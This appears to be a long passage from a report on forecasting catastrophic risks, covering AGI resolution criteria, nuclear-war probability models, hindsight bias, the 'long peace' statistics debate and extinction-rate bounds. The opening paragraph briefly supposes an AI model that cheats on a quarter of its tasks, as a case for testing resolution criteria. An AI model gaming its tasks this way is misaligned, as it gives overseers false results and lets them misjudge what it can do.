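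The best check before forecasting begins is to have several people separately use the draft criteria to resolve invented outcomes. One might be a system that averages 92% on MMLU but gets 70% in law, and another a company that says its robot could build the Ferrari but refuses to show it. If they disagree about a quarter of the cases, the team knows to expect a range like the one in the table and can rewrite the questions. This trial takes a few hours per question and catches only the problems that somebody thinks to invent. A few years ago, people might not have thought of a model that cheats on a quarter of its tasks.

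A question that is easy to score may still not be worth answering. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* recounts that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check that far more easily than the standard in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", but a company can make $100 billion without general intelligence. Metaculus's criteria can be too strict or too weak. A system that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't control a robot, while Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a system could pass without being able to develop new abilities for itself. That market stood at 76% for "too weak", though with only a handful of traders, and it will resolve according to whether its creator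 feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

When a forecast informs decisions about extinction risk, it is better to ask several narrow questions about abilities that would make AI dangerous, such as doing AI research without human help, and one broad question for a named judge to answer. If the narrow forecasts come true and the judge still says "no", the team will at least know that its tests do not match its idea of general AI.

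## Nuclear war estimates: reading near misses after the fact

Scorers can disagree about whether general AI exists, but nobody disputes that there has been no nuclear war since 1945. People disagree about how close the world has come to one. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite indicated that a missile was on its way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed it was a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. The satellite had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Historians can disagree about whether only luck prevented a war or whether the Soviet Union had chosen a sensible officer for the job.

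Researchers who estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war have to use incidents like this one, because the only nuclear war on record is the Second World War, which began before anyone had nuclear weapons and ended when only one country had them. But researchers already know how each incident ended when they decide what it shows. Their models are therefore a good test of the second proposed ground for demotion, which concerns evidence whose strength a team decides only after seeing it.

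### Hellman's chain

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer known for co-inventing public-key cryptography, estimated the chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, calls this apparently the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, write his model as

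yearly rate of war = λ × P1 × P2 × P3

Here λ is the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis. P1 is the chance that such an event leads to a major crisis, P2 the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P3 the chance that this escalates into full-scale war.

Hellman found three initiating events in about 50 years, which makes λ 6% a year. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), they were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a missile-defence system planned for eastern Europe. One of the three led to a major crisis, so P1 is 33%. Hellman had no record from which to estimate P2 or P3, so he let each range from 10% to 50%. Multiplying the four numbers gives a low end of about 0.0002 (0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1) and a high end of about 0.005 (0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5).

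Hellman reported a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or 2% to 39% over a century. He called the range a lower bound because it covers only one route to war. He pointed out that a modern nuclear power plant has a yearly chance of catastrophic failure below 0.0001%, so deterrence is at least as risky as living among 200 to 5,000 such plants.

Two of the four inputs, λ and P1, are based on counts, but they contain less information than they seem to. If Hellman had recognised six initiating events instead of three, λ would have doubled and P1 would have halved, leaving their product at one crisis in 50 years. Because that rate is based on a single event, a standard 95% interval for it runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Combining the extremes of that interval with those of P2 and P3 would widen Hellman's range to between 0.0005% and 2.8%. Baum and colleagues also think he should have given ranges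 for the counted inputs, partly because the sample was so small.

Hellman judged P2 partly by studying the Cuban missile crisis, which he knew had ended peacefully. Beard and colleagues complain that he openly picked his evidence to avoid appearing alarmist. His motive was caution, but a range chosen to look moderate does not show what the evidence supports. His range may also be too narrow. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes an experiment in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time. The ranges missed it 41% of the time at first, and 23% after a round of feedback.

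### From a false alarm to a launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The steps in the model are based on American procedure. When one sensor system gives a warning, operators hold a conference and investigate. If a second system, such as radar, seems to confirm a satellite's warning, they call a higher-level conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide.

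Barrett and colleagues assume looser rules during a crisis, when a single warning can reach the president if operators fail to explain it in time. They also include the possibility that someone mistakes a nuclear terrorist attack for an attack by the other country, though this adds little to the total.

The table shows the main inputs of both models.

| Model | Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
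| Hellman | Events that could start a crisis | 6% a year | Counted, after choosing what qualifies |
| Hellman | Such an event becomes a major crisis | 33% | Counted (one in three) |
| Hellman | A crisis leads to nuclear use | 10% to 50% | Judged |
| Hellman | Nuclear use becomes full-scale war | 10% to 50% | Judged |
| Barrett and colleagues | Warnings from one sensor system | 43 to 255 a year | Counted (US, 1977–83) |
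| Barrett and colleagues | Warnings that a second system seems to confirm | 0 or 2 a year | Counted (US, 1977–83) |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian crisis | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's counts |
| Barrett and colleagues | Leader launches on a false alarm in calm times | 33% on average | Formula applied to one case |
| Barrett and colleagues | Leader launches on a false alarm in a crisis | Anything from 0% to 100% | Assumed, because there are no cases |

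Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range. They did this under two assumptions, because analysts disagree about whether a leader would ever believe an alarm when relations are calm.

| Assumption | Mean yearly risk | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader might launch in calm times or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| A leader would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

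The first interval spans a factor of 350, and the second a factor of 5,000. Barrett and colleagues tell readers to put more weight on ranges and trends than on particular values. Their check against the historical record was also weak, because with 37 years without such a war they could reject only a yearly risk above about 8%.

For the 33%, Barrett and colleagues drew on the one occasion they knew of when a leader explicitly considered a nuclear response to a false alarm. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket off Norway that behaved like a submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the case used to authorise a launch. It was a scientific rocket that Norway had announced in advance, but nobody had told the radar operators.

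Barrett and colleagues estimate the probability of a launch from one peaceful ending. They treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then update on the cases. After n cases without a launch, the average probability is 1/(n + 2), which is one half with no cases, one third after the Norwegian rocket, and one quarter if a second such case ends peacefully. They use the same formula for the chance that a confirmed warning reaches the president.

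The formula counts each false alarm twice, once as a sign that alarms happen and once as a sign that people handle them. Suppose a country has had two confirmed warnings a year for 37 years, or 74 in all, and none has reached its leader. The next warning then has, on average, a 1/76 chance of reaching the leader, so the yearly rate of warnings that do is 2/76, or 2.6%. With only one confirmed warning a year, the rate would be 1/39, also 2.6%. Halving the number of false alarms therefore hardly changes the estimate for this route. Barrett and colleagues note this effect themselves.

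This method uses near misses consistently and doesn't require anyone to judge how frightening an incident was. But the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. The one-in-three chance that a leader launches on a convincing false alarm comes mainly from having only one case. The counts are also weak, because they cover seven years of American data and NORAD, the American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, has not released such figures since the mid-1980s.

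### Sixty incidents and no probability

Five years later, Baum and colleagues built a broader model of nuclear war between any states. It has 14 scenarios, six in which a state knowingly strikes first and eight in which it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. They also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. But they gave no probability or interval, because they thought an estimate would take considerable guesswork and probably be quite wrong.

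The missing information was how close each incident came to war. Baum and colleagues cite one study that found many incidents came quite close and another that found none had come close since 1945. Even the facts are often in dispute. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed the launch. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain, but they were never close to launching the torpedo deliberately.

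The facts of some other incidents are agreed but can easily be read in two ways. In November 1979, a technician loaded a training tape into a live NORAD computer, which indicated a major Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found nothing, and ended the alert after six minutes. The incident can be read as evidence that the safeguards worked, or as a warning, since a State Department official wrote afterwards that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the complacency about handling them.

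Baum and colleagues were right not to rate the incidents, though rating them is hard to avoid altogether. In explaining their model, they write that the Norwegian rocket incident "nearly saw Russia launch nuclear weapons". Barrett co-wrote both papers, and the earlier one used the same incident to lower the estimated probability of a launch.

### How the ending affects the likelihood

Suppose a serious false alarm has a 10% chance of leading to war under a high-risk hypothesis and a 1% chance under a low-risk one. If such alarms are equally common under both, one that ends peacefully favours the low-risk hypothesis by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1, and ten favour it by only 2.6 to 1. A peaceful ending is therefore weak evidence of low risk, as a century without extinction would be.

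Learning more from an incident requires using its details, and interpreting them involves hindsight. In 1961 an American bomber lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell to the ground. Five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion.

Suppose each of the six devices fails independently in a crash, with a probability of 50% under one hypothesis and 10% under another. The probability of exactly five failures is 6 × 0.5⁶, or 9.4%, under the first hypothesis and 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9, or 0.0054%, under the second, so the incident favours the first by about 1,700 to 1. But an analyst could also describe the incident as "at least one device held". The probability of that is 98.4% under the first hypothesis and almost 100% under the second, which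 favours the second by 1.02 to 1.

The more detailed description is better because it leaves out less of what happened. It still doesn't settle the matter, because the ratio of 1,700 depends on the devices failing independently, and one violent crash could easily have disabled several at once. An analyst who finds 1,700 absurd can add a common cause of failure and lower the ratio to almost any value. This need not be dishonest, since each choice has a respectable reason, but the analyst can already see which conclusion each choice leads to.

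Small differences in how analysts judge each incident compound, because the likelihood ratios are multiplied together. If an analyst judges each of ten incidents to be twice as probable under high risk as under low risk, the combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1 in favour of high risk. A colleague who reads the same ten as examples of working safeguards, and judges each to be half as probable under high risk, gets 1,024 to 1 against. If both started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, they end up 99.9% sure of opposite conclusions. Even a ratio of 1.1 per incident gives about 300 to 1 over 60 incidents.

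The incidents also aren't independent, and neither were the tournament's four AI results. Six of the 60 entries in Baum and colleagues' list come from the Cuban missile crisis or the days just after it. More importantly, one opinion about how reliable officers are under pressure may determine all ten of an analyst's ratios. Cotra's Bio Anchors revision had a simpler version of this problem, because she inferred the strength of her evidence from her change of mind.

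### Experiments on hindsight and close calls

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgments of how likely it was. His participants read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, whether or not it had. The first group gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance, while the group told that the British had won gave it more than an even chance. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the account participants considered relevant.

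In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, and they still gave that outcome too high a probability. The same year, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to forecast the results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When students later believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Sincerely trying to ignore the outcome therefore does little to protect an analyst from this bias.

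Because every incident since 1945 has ended without nuclear war, this bias should make peace look inevitable and near misses look safe. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found a similar effect in a 2008 study in which participants judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded, and much more highly than one whose mission had failed, though all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible storm. Those who learned that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, even though the stated chance of damage had not changed.

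Their later work with Matthew Cronin, on hurricanes, showed that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. When people heard that a house had escaped damage in earlier storms, they became less inclined to protect themselves. If the account also mentioned a sign of how bad it could have been, such as a tree falling nearby, the effect weakened or reversed. Anyone writing a case study of a nuclear near miss also chooses whether to include such signs.

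Other biases can make estimates too high. The National Academies committee notes that people overestimate the probability of events that are easy to imagine, especially frightening ones, and that adding detail to a scenario makes it seem more probable when it should seem less so. A vivid account of B-59 can trigger both biases. We therefore can't correct the estimates simply by raising them to offset hindsight.

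In work published in 2001, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to estimate how likely a peaceful or a violent ending had been at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis. Experts who first divided the violent endings into types, such as local or wider fighting and conventional or nuclear war, gave violence a higher probability. Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts who believed in general laws of history, such as the reliability of nuclear deterrence, were more likely to reject close calls that contradicted those laws.

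Estimating alternative outcomes separately can counteract hindsight bias, but it can also lead people to overestimate their combined probability. The National Academies committee cites an experiment in which people's separate estimates of the share of deaths from accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes added up, on average, to about 70% more than estimates for unnatural causes as a whole. A model with 14 scenarios may likewise lead whoever fills in its probabilities to overestimate the total.

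In another study, Tetlock described imaginary discoveries in the Kremlin's archives to specialists on Soviet history. They criticized the research methods more harshly when the discovery contradicted their own view. Opening a real archive may therefore do little to settle an argument between experts who have not said beforehand what would change their minds.

### The problem of old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a separate puzzle in 1980, about evidence that people already know. He raised it against Bayesian accounts of science, in which evidence supports a hypothesis by raising its probability. If we are already certain of a fact, its probability is 1 whichever hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and the fact can't support any hypothesis. Yet astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades when Einstein explained it in 1915, and physicists rightly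 counted it in favour of general relativity.

Hindsight bias is a mistake in estimating a probability, whereas Glymour's problem is about how to represent the support a known fact gives a hypothesis, so it would arise even for an unbiased reasoner. A common reply to Glymour is to use the probability we would have assigned to the fact if we had not known it. This deals with much of the puzzle for Mercury, because general relativity fixes what the orbit should be and Einstein could not adjust the prediction to fit. But a hypothesis such as "deterrence is fragile" doesn't fix how often officers will ignore a satellite warning, so the analyst has to imagine not knowing the outcome, which Fischhoff's participants could not do.

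The second ground for demotion should therefore apply only when the team could have adjusted the likelihood after seeing the evidence, as it can with most accounts of how close an incident came to nuclear war.

### Writing the likelihoods down first

The most direct safeguard is to record the likelihoods before opening the archive. Soviet commanders put nuclear bombers on runway alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise of November 1983 that simulated a nuclear attack, but historians still disagree about how worried Soviet leaders were. Before reading newly released government files, an analyst could write that there is a 30% chance they will show Soviet leaders discussing a launch if the high-risk hypothesis is true, and a 10% chance if the low-risk hypothesis is true. Finding such a discussion would favour high risk by 3 to 1. If the files are complete and contain none, the likelihood ratio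 is 0.7/0.9, which favours low risk by about 1.3 to 1.

The second number follows from the first two probabilities, so the analyst can't choose it. If finding something raises an estimate, not finding it must lower it, and the average of the possible new estimates, weighted by their probability, must equal the old one. Analysts can use this rule to check how they treat false alarms. Suppose high risk means a 30% chance of a serious alarm in any year, and low risk means 15%. Each year with an alarm favours high risk by 2 to 1, and each year without one favours low risk by 0.85/0.70, or 1.2 to 1. The table shows what happens over 20 years.

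| Years with an alarm | Counting only those years | Counting all 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1 for high risk | 3.4 to 1 for low risk |
| 6 | 64 to 1 for high risk | 4.2 to 1 for high risk |

An analyst who works from a list of incidents is likely to leave out the quiet years, because nobody lists those. Including them is an imperfect check, since a year may look quiet merely because its records are secret. The political scientist Andrew Bennett warns that any list of close calls will stay biased and incomplete while data are classified.

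Another safeguard is to use assessors who don't know the outcome. This is only partly possible for real incidents, because every assessor knows that none of them led to nuclear war. But a team could disguise the names and dates, cut each file off at the moment of decision, and ask assessors to predict what happened next, such as whether the officer passed the warning on or the bombers started their engines. Assessors would not know these answers, so the team could score their predictions.

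The American warning data would suit this method well. Between 1977 and 1983, operators held 999 conferences about first warnings and six, or about 0.6% as many, at the next level. If blind assessors estimated that a tenth of the warnings would go further, their estimates would be badly calibrated, at least for that step. Drawing files at random from all 999 would also avoid relying on incidents that became famous because they were frightening. The method would not calibrate estimates of the last step, from a leader's briefing to a launch, but it would show whether the assessors deserve any trust on the earlier steps.

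Forecasters can avoid hindsight by judging a crisis while it is happening. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and would be playing it once a year for as long as the war lasted. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from about 1% a year to about 17%. The figures may be far too high, and Hellman did not base them on a count of events, but knowing how the war ended could not have influenced them. If several analysts made such estimates in every crisis and also forecast smaller steps, such as changes in alert levels, researchers could eventually compare their track records.

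### When the past is all there is

Most of the important incidents are over, so it is too late to record what anyone expected of the Cuban missile crisis before its outcome was known. A defender of the models can fairly reply that historical evidence is all there is, and that discarding it would leave only instinct, which is open to the same biases and harder to inspect. Hellman concedes that a crisis is harder to classify than a cooling pump, which usually either works or has failed, but argues that an estimate accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude can still be useful. Such an estimate could distinguish an annual risk of 1% from one of 1 in 100 million. Beard and colleagues also mention Gordon Woo's argument that risk models should sometimes include events that nearly happened, because a short record will contain too few rare events.

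The reply is right that the evidence shouldn't be discarded, but it doesn't show that anyone can turn the evidence into odds. A team can keep an incident and admit that its likelihood ratio for high risk could reasonably be anywhere between one half and two. After ten such incidents, the combined ratio could be anywhere between 1/1,024 (against high risk) and 1,024 (in favour). Reporting that range discards no evidence and lets readers see that the incidents haven't settled the question.

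Near misses are more useful for finding faults. The 1979 alert showed that a training tape could imitate an attack on a live system, which is a good reason to keep training tapes away from live systems whatever the yearly risk of war. Analysts can also use the models to compare remedies. Barrett and colleagues estimated that if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders more time to decide, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. The proportional reduction depends on the model's structure, but many errors in the overall level of risk would leave it unchanged. In Hellman's chain, for instance, halving any one factor halves the result, however wrong the others are.

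The yearly probabilities should have an exploratory role, since their size depends mostly on judgments and assumptions. The comparisons between remedies can be one input among several. Baum and colleagues in effect gave their own model an exploratory role from the start by publishing its structure without a number.

The National Academies committee took a similar view in 2023. It thought that near misses and false alerts could help with estimates by exposing weaknesses that still exist, but could be interpreted in many ways. Engineers may since have fixed the cause of an old failure, or nobody may yet have noticed the mistaken assumption behind it. The committee wanted analysts to check that past incidents still apply before treating them as statistical data. It also thought that methods for eliciting experts' judgements about nuclear war needed more development and validation. It recommended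 recording explicit probabilities so that researchers could eventually study their accuracy.

The National Academies committee considers narrower questions, such as whether the communications for commanding a country's nuclear forces work as intended, potentially more tractable than the overall risk of nuclear war, and more valuable to decision-makers. Analysts of the overall risk have little direct evidence and a world that keeps changing, and decision-makers often need to know about their own country's systems. Engineers can also predict how often a communications link will fail, then check the prediction by testing the link a thousand times.

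## Wars and extinction: when the record is too short to estimate a risk

There is only one record of how the great powers have behaved since 1945, and we can't repeat it as engineers repeat a test. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the "long peace" because the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war through forty years of provocations, even though other wars continued. Another forty years have now passed without a third world war.

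Either the risk of a catastrophic war has fallen or the peace has lasted through luck. A team estimating that risk needs to know which, because figures based on earlier history will be too high if it has fallen. Several researchers have tried to work out how much longer the peace would have to last before anyone could tell.

### Have great wars become rarer?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that they have in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He says in *Fooled by Belligerence* that he meant the long peace as a fact about the past, not a forecast, but he thinks luck is an unlikely explanation for it. Wars between great powers and between developed states fell almost to zero. Conquest of territory nearly disappeared, and states cut conscription and the share of their income spent on armies. Scholars had noticed many of these changes decades earlier, so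 Pinker did not pick them out afterwards to explain a lucky run.

That is a fair defence against the charge of hindsight, but the later years of peace add little to it. If great wars used to come twice a century and now come a tenth as often, the forty years without one since Gaddis wrote are only about twice as likely under the new rate as under the old. One of Pinker's signs has also weakened, because Russia has been trying to annex parts of Ukraine.

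*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) analyzes 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The death tolls have a heavy tail: enormous wars are rare, but far more common than a bell curve would imply. The tail of the best-fitting curve is so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite if wars could grow without limit. No war can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb capped the curve at the world's population. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to today's population, the recorded average is 18 million deaths, while the capped curve gives 37 million. The recorded average is lower because the largest possible wars have not happened. But the higher figure depends on the curve holding for wars bigger than any in history.

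Cirillo and Taleb also found that conflicts with more than 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at a constant rate, the chance of sixty years without one is about 52%, so a gap of that length is no sign that the rate has changed. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb's later restatement, gives an average gap of 136 years for conflicts with at least 10 million deaths.

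In their abstract, Cirillo and Taleb call their results "at variance" with claims of a long peace, but they later write that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change. Only the later statement follows from their analysis.

In the talk *Pinker versus Taleb*, the economist Michael Spagat (2017) accuses Cirillo and Taleb of fitting a model with no trend, failing to reject it, and concluding that there is no trend. Suppose a coin gives 250 heads in 500 tosses, then somebody bends it and it gives 35 heads in the next 50. A test of all 550 tosses, with 285 heads, does not reject a fair coin, but a test of the last 50 alone does.

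Spagat also doubts that one unchanging process has produced wars since Boudica's revolt against the Romans. Cirillo and Taleb's figures give this doubt some support. If wars broke out at a constant rate, the gaps between them would differ from the average gap by about 74% on average, but for conflicts that killed more than 5 million people the figure is 122%. Incomplete ancient records might explain the difference. Outsiders could not check this in 2017 because Cirillo and Taleb were refusing to share their data.

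### Clauset's test

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) looked directly at the period after the Second World War. He used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War, the database that most researchers in this dispute use. He started from a model that Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s, in which wars begin at random at a constant rate and their sizes follow a power law. Under a power law, the probability of a war falls as a fixed power of its death toll. In Clauset's fit, a war with ten times as many battle deaths is only about 3.4 times as rare.

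In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) simulated many histories in which nothing changed in 1945. For each one, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The real record has 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long as 1940 to 2003 with as few large wars.

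The percentage is so high partly because a quiet period counts wherever it falls in the 181 years. The table compares Clauset's result with two simpler calculations, which cover only 1940 to 2003 and assume that large wars occur at a constant rate.

| Comparison | Chance of five or fewer large wars in 64 years |
|---|---|
| Any such period between 1823 and 2003 (Clauset) | 62% |
| 1940–2003 only, at the average rate for 1823–2003 | 15% |
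| 1940–2003 only, at the rate for 1823–1939 | 5% |

The last figure is calculated as if the earlier rate were known exactly, and allowing for the uncertainty in that rate raises the chance to about 10%. Scholars named the long peace only once they had seen it, which is a good reason to count as Clauset did. But somebody could reasonably have chosen 1945 in advance, because the first nuclear weapons had just ended a world war. Spagat also quotes a draft in which Clauset called the postwar reduction in large conflicts "statistically unusual".

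Clauset then asked how long the peace would have to last to settle the matter. He ran the simulations forward from 2003, assuming that real large wars would keep occurring every 12.8 years. The real total would fall below 95% of the simulated ones only after another 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, this would take only a few decades less.

The rate of large wars had halved, but 64 years were too few to distinguish this from luck. Clauset thinks a dramatic shift would have shown up, so the test still limits how much can have changed. He told Nautilus that a model with information about where wars happened, who fought them and why might need less time to detect a change.

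### What later studies added

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached an even gloomier conclusion in his 2019 book *Only the Dead*. He told 80,000 Hours that he had tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one, and only at the end of the Cold War. According to a passage from the book in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the rate at which states started conflicts, leaving aside the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Braumoeller was most worried about escalation, and told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that the process that had turned two conflicts into world wars still existed.

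Other researchers searched for a change point, a date at which the distribution of battle deaths shifted. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) found that the most likely date was 1950. An earlier analysis by the same statisticians had put it at 1965, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) used methods designed for heavy tails and found candidates in 1910 and 1950, and possibly in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s. Hjort told the Oslo magazine Apollon that the date was uncertain but the difference between the periods before and after it was clear.

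These methods use the sizes of all the wars, not just the largest, so they can detect smaller changes than Clauset's count. For the same reason, they may detect a change in ordinary wars that does not extend to the largest ones.

The biggest advance came from better data. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out that for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Correlates of War list of interstate wars includes only belligerents that Britain or France recognised as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it leaves out the Opium Wars in China. This makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful and hides any later decline. Using a newer database, Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they found that wars became much less frequent after 1950. The evidence was still strong when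 they looked only at wars above the median size.

Spagat and colleagues chose 1950 based on earlier studies of overlapping data, so their analysis isn't an independent test of that date. They argue that the Korean War taught both sides to keep their conflicts limited, an argument historians had made long before statisticians found the date. Some of the fall in battle deaths reflects better military medicine. Spagat and colleagues count that part of the fall as part of the decline, while other scholars treat it as an illusion.

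Conventional wars have therefore probably become less frequent since 1950. It is much harder to say whether wars on the scale of the Second World War have too, because there have been so few of them. Pinker agrees with Taleb that no single number can summarise the expected damage from all future wars, and he notes that the chance of war may have fallen while the damage from the worst possible war has grown.

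### What a silent record can show

A record without events puts an upper bound on the yearly risk. If an event has the same probability p every year, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. If the yearly risk were any higher, n years without the event would be less than 5% likely, so 3/n is the upper bound with 95% confidence. With 37 years of data on nuclear war, Barrett and colleagues could therefore reject only a yearly risk above about 8%.

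Telling two hypotheses apart also takes many years. If one puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and the other at 1%, the ratio of their likelihoods after n years without an event is (0.999/0.99)^n.

| Years without the event | Upper bound on yearly risk | Support for 0.1% over 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (since the release of ChatGPT) | 53% | 1.04 to 1 |
| 81 (since 1945) | 3.6% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 331 | 0.9% | 20 to 1 |
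| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8,500 to 1 |

It takes about 330 years without an event to favour an annual risk of 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1, and about 3,300 to favour 0.01% over 0.1% as strongly. The same arithmetic explains a figure in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, where Braumoeller estimated that the very largest wars would have to stay absent for another 70 to 75 years, making roughly 150 in all, before anyone could be confident that the rate had changed. He put the historical average at one or two such wars a century. At two a century, 150 years without one has a 5% probability, while at one a century it takes 300 years to reach that probability.

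All of this assumes a constant risk. If the risk varies, a record with no catastrophe limits only the total risk over the whole period, and the current risk could be much higher than the average. Suppose the yearly risk was 0.1% for 71 years and then rose to 5% for ten. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe for all 81 years would be 56%, compared with 92% if the risk had stayed at 0.1%. The ratio between these chances is less than 2 to 1, so the record would be only weak evidence against a fiftyfold rise in risk.

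A record in which an event has never occurred can set an upper bound on its risk but no lower bound above zero, so it can't show that the risk is large enough to worry about.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

The same calculation becomes useful when the record is long enough. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall applied it to natural causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, so 3/n gives a yearly risk below about 1 in 67,000, or 0.15% a century. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because at that level the chance of surviving so long would be less than one in a million. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, at which the chance would be 10%.

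The bound covers every natural hazard that humans have faced throughout that time, including any that nobody has identified, so calculating it did not require a list of possible causes.

One objection is that people could only have observed survival, because any species that can ask about its extinction risk has survived so far. Taken to its extreme, this observer selection effect, which also produces the anthropic shadow, implies that our survival provides no evidence about the risk.

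The extreme version is hard to accept. Imagine a million worlds where the yearly risk is 1 in 20,000 and another million where it is 1 in 200,000. After 200,000 years, people survive in about 45 of the dangerous worlds and about 368,000 of the safer ones. Someone who knows only that their species has lasted this long should think they probably live in a safer world. Philosophers disagree about whether such imaginary populations are a fair guide, but other evidence points the same way. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall found their bounds consistent with how often other mammals and other human-like species have died out, which researchers can study because those extinctions left humans alive to observe them.

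Natural hazards also suit the assumption of a constant rate, because large asteroids probably arrive about as often now as they did 100,000 years ago. The assumption doesn't suit man-made risks. Nuclear weapons have existed for 0.04% of the 200,000 years, and powerful AI for even less, so the long record contains almost no information about either. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall say they can't offer a similar guarantee for risks that humans have recently introduced.

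The bound still helps indirectly in assessing those risks. The median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%. Under the bound, natural causes can account for at most about 0.12 percentage points of that, so anyone who accepts the estimate must attribute nearly all of it to human activity.

### Should governments use AI extinction probabilities?

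Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a forecaster's estimate is used to justify a restriction, the forecaster therefore has to be able to explain the estimate to a sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to do this and think all three fail for AI.

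An inductive estimate is based on how often something happened in similar past cases, as when an insurer looks at other drivers in the same city. For car accidents, the choice of comparison group might change the estimate by only 20%. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

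A deductive estimate comes from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to calculate how often large ones occur and how much dust would ruin harvests. For AI, the nearest equivalents are models such as Bio Anchors, which rest on much less well-supported assumptions and do not cover loss of control.

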